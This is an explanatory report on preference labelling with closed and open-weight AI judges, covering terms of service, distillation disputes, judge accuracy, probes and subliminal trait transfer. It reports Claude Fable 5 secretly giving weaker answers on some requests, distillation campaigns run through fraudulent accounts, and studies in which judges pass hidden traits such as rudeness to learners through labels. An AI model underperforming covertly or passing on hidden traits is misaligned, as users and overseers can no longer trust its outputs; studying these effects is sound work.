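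OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of model outputs, but a lab that owns its labels can still breach its contract by training on them. Someone who downloads another group's labels faces less legal risk than the group that bought them, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Zephyr, for example, was trained on GPT-4 ratings that the UltraFeedback team had collected. However, Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, which could plausibly cover publishing a dataset of Claude's labels.

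Some companies avoid using data from closed models in their own work. Researchers from the Toyota Research Institute contributed to Sharma and colleagues' study of closed labellers, but according to a footnote in the paper, the institute uses no OpenAI or Anthropic data internally.

Academic groups have mostly kept using closed labellers. Hong and colleagues, for example, trained a small open-weight model on GPT-5.2's scores in 2026, well after these clauses became standard. The practical risk to a university group is probably low while it publishes research, but it rises if someone wants to turn the trained model into a product.

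### Fable 5

In June 2026 open-model researchers complained that Anthropic was cutting them off from its best model. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud platform already barred customers from training competing models (Anthropic, 2024). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, added a technical safeguard.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the relevant passage from the system card, the safety document that accompanied the release. Anthropic had made Fable less effective on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. It did this by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activations, or adding a small set of retrained weights. Users would get weaker answers without being told. Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic,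 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, called the policy "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the safeguard visible. According to the change log in its revised system card, flagged requests now go to an Opus model, a less capable member of the Claude family.

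The development work that Anthropic named did not include preference labelling. Anthropic treated distillation attempts separately and openly from the start. According to the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer such requests and the user would be told. The hidden safeguard is still a warning for anyone who buys labels. If a model secretly writes worse code, the code may fail and reveal the problem, but a worse verdict looks exactly like a good one, so a lab might train on thousands of them before noticing.

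The visible safeguard can also disrupt labelling. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers screen every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 for distillation, among other things. When a check blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model takes over by default, but developers who call the model from their own programs must set up that fallback themselves. Without it, the service returns a normal success code with a note that the model stopped, so a labelling script that checks only for errors could record a refusal as a completed request. If the developer sets up the fallback, some labels may come from Opus, and the lab has to record which ones. Anthropic also charges for requests that it refuses as distillation, even when the refusal comes before any output.

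An ordinary labelling run could trip a provider's checks for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists several signs of distillation, including a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. Ai2's annotation of Tülu 3, with its many thousands of near-identical rating requests, would fit that description well. The resemblance is only partial, because Anthropic also looks for coordination across many accounts, which an honest lab would not show. But an automatic check can't easily distinguish a university's labelling run from a competitor's by the prompts alone.

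Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, the kinds of access that small open projects tend to have. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The reason appeared to be a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safety rules. Anthropic considered this one minor and thought the order was a misunderstanding. The Commerce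 Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*.

A lab that started labelling with Fable on launch day would have lost access after three days, for more than two weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the lab could have continued with Opus, but its dataset would then have mixed labels from two models. No contract would have prevented the interruption, because the order came from outside it. This is an extreme case, but it affected one of the strongest models on the market and cut off customers who had broken no rules.

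### The distillation dispute

The year's larger dispute was about Chinese companies. In a 12 February memo to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused the start-up DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo, described distillation as having an established model evaluate the answers of a newer one. That covers only labelling, which is one form of distillation. The memo also mentions preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. But a developer can run DPO on verdicts from any source, so the phrase doesn't establish that a closed model supplied the verdicts.

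Anthropic's accusation, published on 23 February, is more specific. The company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It broke the total down by company:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading against rubrics; rewriting politically sensitive queries |
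| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; computer use; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents; tool use |

Only DeepSeek's list of aims includes grading. Anthropic describes rubric-based tasks that made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning", which is the labeller's job. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the alleged exchanges, and grading was one of its three aims, so if the lists are complete, well under 1% of the exchanges used Claude as a labeller. Most of the rest seem to have gone into demonstrations and training tasks.

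This is one company's account of its rivals. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a specific lab with high confidence, using account and network data, and that industry partners corroborated some of the findings. It published totals and categories but no logs that an outsider could check. Mahmood noted in testimony to the House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. That makes it more likely that something of the kind was going on, but doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures.

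The dispute reached the White House in July. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and investors sold American technology shares in response to its capabilities. On 22 July, the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, welcomed the intervention and called such distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

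The dates leave little time for Kimi K3 to have been distilled from Fable 5. Anthropic's customers had access to Fable 5 for three days in June and about fifteen in July before Kimi K3 came out. About eighteen days is very little time to build a large model, though it is enough for a round of fine-tuning. How much distillation has contributed to the progress of open models in general is a separate and much-disputed question.

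In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second point is hard to dispute. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. It objects to competitors distilling a lab's models without permission.

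Critics see a double standard here. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the commentator mkotlikov argued that Anthropic built its models by ingesting the open internet, then called people thieves for treating its outputs the same way. Howard's complaint about Fable applies to labelling in particular, because a company with a strong closed model can use it to grade its own next model while its contract stops customers from doing the same for theirs.

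Anthropic gives two reasons for its rule against competing models, beyond its commercial interest. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation lets foreign labs close the lead that American limits on chip exports are meant to preserve. Results from Tülu 3 partly support the first reason, because its safety average fell during preference training on labels that mostly rated other qualities. But that is a reason for a lab to add safety labels, and the rule also covers competing models that are safe. The export argument has little bearing on an American university, which can buy the chips.

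On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories defended distillation as a legitimate technique (Fortune, 2026) and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against abuse instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI signed later, and by early August there were 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them have an obvious interest because they sell chips or services to people who run open models.

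The letter mainly defends open weights and distillation as a technique. Even if the signatories got everything they asked for, a small lab's access to its closed labeller would not be much more secure, because a commercial framework would consist largely of contracts, and the contracts already forbid training competitors.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in late July the US administration was backing open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft, which would let it act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. Tom's Hardware also mentioned a reported push to ban Chinese models altogether. Such a ban could prevent labs in the United States from replacing a closed labeller with a Chinese open-weight one.

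### Keeping the same labeller

Even a lab with permission and an account in good standing depends on the owner to keep the model running. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, and Anthropic has to give only 30 days' notice. It can suspend an account sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is training a competing model. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks its agreement, sometimes without notice.

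Owners also retire models. GPT-4V rated the responses in VLFeedback, a dataset Li and colleagues published in 2024. Developers first got access to GPT-4V as a preview model, which OpenAI shut down on 6 December of that year. The existing ratings are still usable, but nobody can now get new ones from the same labeller.

That matters because each new learner does best with pairs that include its own responses, and those pairs need new labels. A group that wanted to extend VLFeedback to a new model would have to use a different labeller, and Li and colleagues' measurement of GPT-4V's agreement with people would not apply to the replacement. The group also could not rerun the original labelling to check whether a surprising result came from the method or from chance.

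Retiring a closed model does less harm when it isn't used as a labeller. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the fixed opponent in AlpacaEval, in January 2024, but it can still serve as the opponent because its answers to the test instructions are saved.

A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's agreement lets the company update its services periodically and requires notice only when an update materially reduces what they do. An update that slightly increased a model's preference for long answers would not meet that condition, so OpenAI could make it without notice. Customers did know that Anthropic had retrained Fable 5's safety classifier before the model returned in July. Because the classifier could pass requests to Opus, Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, reran its benchmark on 4 July to measure how often Fable still answered the requests sent to it.

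An unannounced update to a closed labeller could leave a dataset with a preference that neither version of the labeller had. Suppose a lab labels pairs in which the two answers are equally good but one is longer. For the first half of the run, the labeller picks the longer answer 70% of the time. The owner then updates the model, and the rate drops to 50%. In the finished dataset, the longer answer is chosen in 60% of pairs. If the lab didn't record when it collected each label, it can't separate the two halves.

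To detect changes in the labeller, the lab can set aside 500 pairs at the start and have the labeller judge them again each week. If the labeller normally repeats its own verdict on 95% of them, chance will move that figure by about one point either way, so a drop to 88% would be a clear sign of a change. Each check would cost about $20 at the four cents a pair that GPT-4o cost for Tülu 3. If the labeller has changed, the lab still can't get the old model back.

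A closed service may also withhold the probabilities behind a labeller's verdicts. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each. A verdict of A at 95% is much firmer than one at 55%, but a customer who receives only the letter can't tell them apart. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used these probabilities as its labels, which was easy for researchers at Google working with Google's own model. An outside customer gets them only if the service returns them.

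If the labeller doesn't return probabilities, a lab can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is expensive. Estimating a 55% preference to within about five points takes around 100 repetitions, or $4 a pair at Tülu 3's prices. A lab that uses standard DPO doesn't need the probabilities, but without them it loses an easy way to discard pairs on which the labeller was close to guessing.

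Owners of closed models also guard their models' reasoning. Anthropic classes attempts to extract Fable's summarised thinking as distillation, and it has built detectors for prompts that draw out step-by-step reasoning for use as training data. A lab may still ask for a short written rationale with each score, as Cui and colleagues did for UltraFeedback. But the model writes that rationale for the reader, and it may leave out what decided the score. If a closed labeller starts to favour confident but wrong answers, the lab can see the pattern in the labels but has few ways to trace the cause.

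## What changes when an open-weight labeller replaces a closed one?

A lab can avoid depending on a closed labeller by downloading an open-weight one. In the simplest switch, the prompts, responses and learner stay the same, and the new labeller is still much larger than the learner. Ai2 tested this switch while building Tülu 3.

### Five labellers for one learner

Lambert and colleagues took 10,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback and had five models label the dataset's own responses to them. Three labellers were closed OpenAI models, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70B. Each set of labels was used to train an 8B model with DPO, and Ai2 scored the five resulting models on the same twelve benchmarks. Scores on three of the benchmarks appear below, beside the average. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and AlpacaEval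 2 is a newer version of the chat test that Sharma and colleagues used.

| Labeller | Weights | Average of 12 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | closed | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

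The larger Llama came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o, and all the labellers scored within 0.7 points of each other. Some of that difference is chance. When Ai2 repeated the SFT stage of its 8B model on identical data with five random seeds, the average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so a gap of 0.1 isn't meaningful. The smaller Llama's 0.7-point gap may be real, but it's hard to tell from a trial with only one score per labeller. Its deficit on IFEval amounts to about a dozen prompts.

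These gaps look less trivial beside the gain from DPO itself, which was also small. In a related test on UltraFeedback, an early Tülu 3 checkpoint averaged 55.7 before preference training. If the labeller trial started from about the same place, GPT-4o's labels added 1.6 points and Llama 70B's added 0.9. Switching from GPT-4o to Llama 70B could then have lost almost half the benefit. But in the related test, which held the labels fixed, the average ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the algorithm and training settings, a far wider range than any change of labeller produced.

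The trial was also easy for the labellers. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of 2023 and earlier, and Lambert and colleagues suspect that most of them were weaker than their own 70B learner. When one answer is plainly better than another, any strong labeller will pick it, so DPO gets the same pair whichever labeller is used. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 70B might be much clearer on two good answers that differ in one step of an argument. The result therefore supports the swap for a small learner and ordinary chat data, but provides little evidence about a learner near the frontier.

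*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims more broadly in its subtitle that post-training "is robust to erroneous rewards". That fits the flat scores in Ai2's trial. The claim is most plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel over many thousands of labels, unlike a bias that pushes every label the same way.

### Who grades in current pipelines

Ai2 stayed with GPT-4o in 2024 for its convenience, price and speed, but those advantages depended on labelling a dataset once, before training began. Many newer pipelines use reinforcement learning, which requires scoring the new responses of the model being trained at every step before the next step can start. A program can check a maths answer or run a piece of code, but open-ended answers need a model as grader.

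According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA made its grader by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, as a judge. The company trained it on HelpSteer3, its own preference dataset, along with a set of human votes from the Chatbot Arena website and some synthetic safety examples. The grader's scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two public tests of judges, rose steadily during this training. The learner has roughly 30 billion parameters, so it is still much smaller than the labeller.

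*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same grader. It reads the conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA compares every pair of responses to a prompt, adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for answers that are both short and good.

Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning used 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, or about 15,000 per step across the 128 prompts. At the four cents a pair that GPT-4o cost for Tülu 3, one step would cost about $600, and a training run has many steps. A company with its own processors therefore has a financial reason to run the grader itself.

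*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that StepFun, another Chinese developer, made its grader by fine-tuning a copy of its own SFT model, the same model the grader would train, on curated preference pairs. The grader compares each new response with a fixed reference answer, and a length penalty stops responses from growing during training. With this method, StepFun doesn't depend on an outside labeller, but the grader starts out no stronger than the model it trains.

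*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set of specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own domain. DeepSeek used to follow this with a final round of mixed reinforcement learning, but has replaced that round entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes a response and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each token. This gives the learner much more feedback than a single verdict on the response, but a lab can only use the method if it can read the teacher's probabilities.

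Closed judges are still used for small training runs. *Autorubric* (2026) trained on only about 320 prompts and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score responses against expert checklists. The judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the models before and after training, and its grades also suggested an improvement, but the result was inconclusive.

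Closed models are also still used as evaluators. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), open-weight judges supply the rewards, while GPT-4o grades the trained models. A lab can therefore train on open labels and still tune its training recipe towards outputs that GPT-4o scores highly.

These reports cover only a few developers, but one of them is NVIDIA, an American company that could easily afford a closed judge and chose an open-weight one it could retrain. That choice carries a political risk, because some in Washington reportedly want a ban on Chinese models, which could cover Qwen.

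### How open judges compare with closed ones

Comparing open and closed judges directly requires testing them against the same human labels. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for a narrow task in *LLMAdBench*. They placed an advertisement at one of four points in a chatbot's answer and asked people to compare two versions that differed only in the placement. They collected more than 18,000 judgements on questions such as which version reads more smoothly and which people prefer overall. Eight leading models then predicted those judgements by choosing the first version, the second or a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

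| Judge | Weights | Correct when the ad was marked as sponsored | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | closed | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 47.2% | 49.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 44.0% | 46.2% |
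| Qwen3-8B | open | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained on human labels | open | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Kimi K3 trailed the best closed judge by less than one point, with or without a label on the ad, and beat Claude and Grok. On average, the four large open models trailed the four closed ones by about 1.8 points when the ad carried a label and 0.9 when it didn't. These gaps are small, but all eight models did badly. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, even the most stable judge failed to swap its answer about a quarter of the time. A majority vote of all eight still did worse than the retrained Qwen.

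Where to put an advertisement is a matter of taste, so this test can't show whether open judges keep up when the better answer is the one with a correct proof. The evidence there is less encouraging. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight public sets of human-labelled pairs. On average, the judges agreed with the human label 57.7% of the time. On JudgeBench, one of the harder sets, they agreed 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The panel includes some tiny models, so the average understates what a 400-billion-parameter judge can do. Because open-weight judges vary so widely in ability, a lab has to test the particular one it wants to use.

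### What a lab can do with the weights

A lab that has the weights can easily read the probabilities behind a verdict. Suppose a labeller puts 80% on response X over response Y when X is shown first, and 40% when Y is shown first. X averages 60% and wins. A lab that receives only the verdicts would see the first response win both times and couldn't tell which response the labeller prefers. Across the eight sets, averaging the two orders this way raised the judges' mean agreement with people from 57.7% to 62.5% and needed no human labels.

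A lab can also retrain an open-weight judge. Ai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B was the worst judge in the table until they trained it with DPO on human comparisons. It then beat every frontier model, despite having less general knowledge, because it had learned what these particular people wanted. The training and test data came from different conversations, so it could not simply have memorised the test items.

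But retraining can make a judge less accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of Mistral Small, an open-weight judge with 24 billion parameters, on 3,349 human labels and tested it on 590 other comparisons. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9% overall, and from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety comparisons. On the rest, it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 71.5%. They used a standard recipe without tuning it, so a more careful attempt might have avoided the loss.

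### Labels from inside the judge

As a model reads a pair of responses, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The final verdict reflects only a small part of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the activations could be used to judge responses more accurately than the verdict does. They left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict the human label from readings of the activations. The probe for the 24-billion-parameter judge had 41 parameters. Trained on the same 3,349 labels, it matched the human label on 75.3% of the same 590 comparisons, compared with 70.0% for the unmodified judge and 65.9% for the retrained one.

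Retraining can outperform probing. In a separate comparison, LoRA, a lighter form of retraining that trains a small set of added weights, raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4% on the same labels.

The probe's advantage also depends heavily on the data. It was greatest on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs chosen so that the more polished answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts there, averaged over both orders, were right only 45.6% of the time, while the simplest probe reached 75.8%. But always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on LLMBar. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the same probe reached 61.0%, so more than half of its lead over guessing had come from those features. A richer probe still reached 68.6% after the same correction, which suggests that the judges encode some information about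 quality that their verdicts don't reflect.

On ordinary chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the simple probe scored 62.3%, while averaging the two orders without a probe scored 61.6%. Probing gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge rates one answer at a time against a rubric, which limits its use in pipelines that score responses against checklists.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether better labels make better learners. They labelled sets of pairs in three ways, using the judge's verdict, the probe and the original human label. They then trained small learners on each set of labels with DPO and evaluated them on held-out human-labelled pairs.

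| Pairs | Judge | Learner | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, a learner trained on the judge's verdicts came to prefer the wrong answers, and training on the probe's labels corrected this. That result rests on only 80 test items, and a learner could do well on them by learning to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, a public test of judges, the gains were 1 to 3 points. The probe's labels therefore look most useful for correcting a judge with a known bias, when a lab has a few hundred human labels from the same kind of data to train the probe on.

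Probes may also make a small number of human labels go further. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and ran preference training on the result. The learners trained this way beat learners trained directly on the 500 pairs. In two of three settings, they also beat learners trained on 50 to 100 times as many original labels. Google's researchers estimated that one human label on a pair of summaries costs 67 cents. At that price, 500 labels would cost $335 and 50,000 would cost $33,500.

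Those wins depend on the judgements of Qwen 2.5 14B, which Galatolo and Beloucif used to grade the learners. In their own tests, its successor, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with the human labels only 47.2% of the time on one of the three datasets. A probe agreed with those labels 57% to 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between human annotators on that dataset.

### What else the labels carry

A learner trained on a labeller's preferences picks up whatever consistently influences them, including things other than quality. Suppose a labeller's developer has trained it to decline questions about drug doses. When one response gives a dose and another declines, the labeller will tend to prefer the refusal, and DPO will make the learner more likely to refuse such questions.

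Ai2's trial offers a little evidence on this. The five learners' average safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8, and the one that learned from Llama 405B matched the one that learned from GPT-4o. Meta's and OpenAI's ideas of a safe answer evidently had about the same effect on the learner. But UltraFeedback was not designed as a set of safety prompts, and a dataset full of borderline requests could have produced larger differences.

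Political limits are a larger worry with Chinese labellers. Chinese rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. If a Qwen model had to compare a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests with an evasive one, it might well choose the evasive one, and nothing in the label would reveal the bias. NVIDIA trained its Qwen grader further on human votes, but this would correct the problem only if the votes included comparisons of that kind. A lab can test for the problem by writing a few hundred pairs on sensitive subjects and checking which answers the labeller prefers. It can run the same test on an American labeller, whose developer has set its own limits.

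Some errors are shared across developers. When the advertisements in *LLMAdBench* carried no label, people liked them best late in the answer but before its end. Seven of the eight frontier judges, all but Mistral Large 3, preferred them at the very end. Claude Opus 4.6 put 69% of its preference on the very end, compared with 28% for the human readers. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Kimi K3 would not have corrected this error.

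An open labeller may also have learned its preferences from a closed one. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, Qwen 3 14B agreed with 89.9% of the labels in Nectar, which came from GPT-4. It did no better than chance on HH-RLHF, which has human labels. Human labels are noisier, which explains part of the difference, but a model that agrees with GPT-4 this often is not a very independent replacement for it.

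An open-weight labeller can itself be trained on data from other models, including closed ones. *Open and Shut*, an essay on the blog argmin, describes this in Olmo, the model family for which Ai2 publishes all of its training data. Meta's Llama annotated one of the mathematics collections, Qwen wrote some of the later mathematics data, and GPT-4 supplied reasoning for some of the harder problems. Even a lab that used Olmo as its labeller would inherit something from three other developers, one of them closed.

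Alignment can narrow what a labeller recognises. Galatolo and Beloucif studied a small Llama model on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The pretrained version's activations for chosen and rejected answers were visibly separate, but the aligned version had lost much of that separation. On the standard datasets, alignment increased it. These results concern activations in small models and don't directly measure how well larger ones judge. They do suggest a use for open weights that no closed service offers, because a lab can often download the pretrained version too and train its probe on that.

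### Traits that no one can see in the data

A model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data, even when a reader could find no trace of them there. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on another model's number sequences could pick up traits such as a fondness for a particular animal, although the sequences contained no reference to it. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, normally required both models to start from the same base model.

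In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference through its labels alone. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of a number sequence. A second copy, given an instruction saying that it loved cats, was the judge. For each continuation, they measured how much more likely the judge was to write it with the instruction than without it. They used the highest-scoring continuation as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. After DPO on these pairs, the learner's preference for cats rose relative to a control, and it fell when they reversed the labels. A preference for lions also transferred, while pandas gave the weakest effect.

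A single bit per pair was therefore enough to carry the trait. But Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral judge's scores, which left only the part that came from the love of cats. A real labeller's verdict mostly reflects other things. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score. Their learners, with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers and were rewarded according to how likely the judge would have been to write the same list. The judge was the learner's own base model, instructed or trained to favour a particular animal. They compared each run with another in which the judge favoured a different animal.

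They tried 48 combinations of learner, judge, animals and type of list. Two failed a validity check, and in 18 of the other 46 the learner's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shift was small. In a typical successful case, the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by about 7% between the two runs, and the learner's actual answers changed in only two combinations. The judge's preference reached the learner through trivial features of the text. A judge that loved elephants gave slightly better scores to syllables that shared letters with "elephant", and in number lists the preference was conveyed by the size of the numbers.

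The effect faded when the judge was a different model. With a judge from the other model family, none of the 46 valid combinations met the criterion for transfer. In eight combinations that had worked, Kim and Choi also replaced the judge with larger 8B models, one of them from the learner's own family, and again found no transfer. The new judges' favourite animals could still be detected in their scores, but on different strings, which didn't push this learner in the same direction. These results don't prove that transfer is absent, especially because the effect was small to begin with.

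The same method can also pass on traits that a developer would not want, even though the learners see only scores on nonsense strings. When the judge's instruction expressed a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, 6 of 12 combinations showed a detectable shift by the end of training, 4 towards the judge's preference and 2 away from it.

Images don't seem to stop a labeller's preference from passing to the learner. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a visible preference produced numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a learner trained on them from the same starting model took on part of the preference. The learner's wording also moved towards the biased model's, even after the researchers had removed the animal names.

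Most of this is reassuring if a lab only swaps one labeller for another. A large Qwen model doesn't share a base model with the NVIDIA learner it grades, just as GPT-4o didn't share one with Llama. The risk rises when a lab makes the grader from the learner itself, as StepFun does, or uses on-policy distillation between models with a common ancestor, as DeepSeek appears to. Closed labellers very rarely share a base with an open-weight learner, so moving to open weights can introduce this risk. A lab can largely avoid it by choosing a labeller from a different model family.

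## How good are labels from a model no stronger than the learner?

The open-weight labellers in Ai2's trial and NVIDIA's pipeline were far larger than the models they helped train. A developer whose learner is already the best open-weight model can't download a stronger labeller, and a small lab may not have the hardware to run one. Either could use a model the same size as the learner, a smaller one, or the learner itself. Labels from these models can still improve the learner, sometimes nearly as much as labels from a much larger model. But the labeller tends to miss errors it would make itself, and collecting more of its labels doesn't help.

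### Errors the labeller would make itself

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well models judge corrections they couldn't have made. OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 hard prompts, mostly about software, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of small error, for 2,000 in total. In one case it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones.

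A model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a note explaining how to fix the error and once without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the cases where only the revision written with the note fixed the error, so a judge comparing the two revisions should always prefer the corrected one.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct choices by the writer itself |
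|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 54.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the small Qwen model's revisions well, but it did much worse on those of Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to it in ability. The errors that Flash couldn't fix unaided were hard for the stronger model to notice too. Qwen3-8B was 13 points worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging its own revisions. (Judges could declare a tie, which counted as a mistake, so 54% is better than guessing.)

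They also had Flash judge Qwen's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it had fixed without a note, and 72.2% of the time on problems where it had needed one. Some problems are probably hard for every model, so the gap doesn't prove that Flash has blind spots of its own. Either way, a developer gets the least reliable labels on the problems where the learner most needs correcting.

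Differences in style made the judging harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred an intact answer to its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time when the two differed in almost nothing else. Two separate revisions also differ in wording and layout. The revisions written without a note contained more stylistic changes, and the judge tended to favour those. One way to make the judge's task easier is to split an answer into single claims and check each one, as Yu and colleagues do in *RLAIF-V*.

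A labeller can also hold back a learner that becomes stronger than it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked correct when the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because they lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. This setup is close to a worst case, since a labeller that reads a learner's full argument might be persuaded by it.

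### What random errors cost

The simplest kind of labelling error has no pattern. Suppose response A would win a comparison with probability $p$ if the labels were perfect, and the labeller flips each label with probability $e$. The learner then sees A win either when A should win and the label is intact, or when A should lose and the label is flipped:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

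Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Random errors therefore shrink A's lead over one half to $1-2e$ times its true size, and reverse it only if the labeller is wrong more than half the time.

A smaller lead takes more data to detect. The sampling error in an observed win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so a lead that has shrunk to $1-2e$ times its original size needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to be detected as reliably. With $e = 25\%$, the lead halves and the developer needs four times as many pairs.

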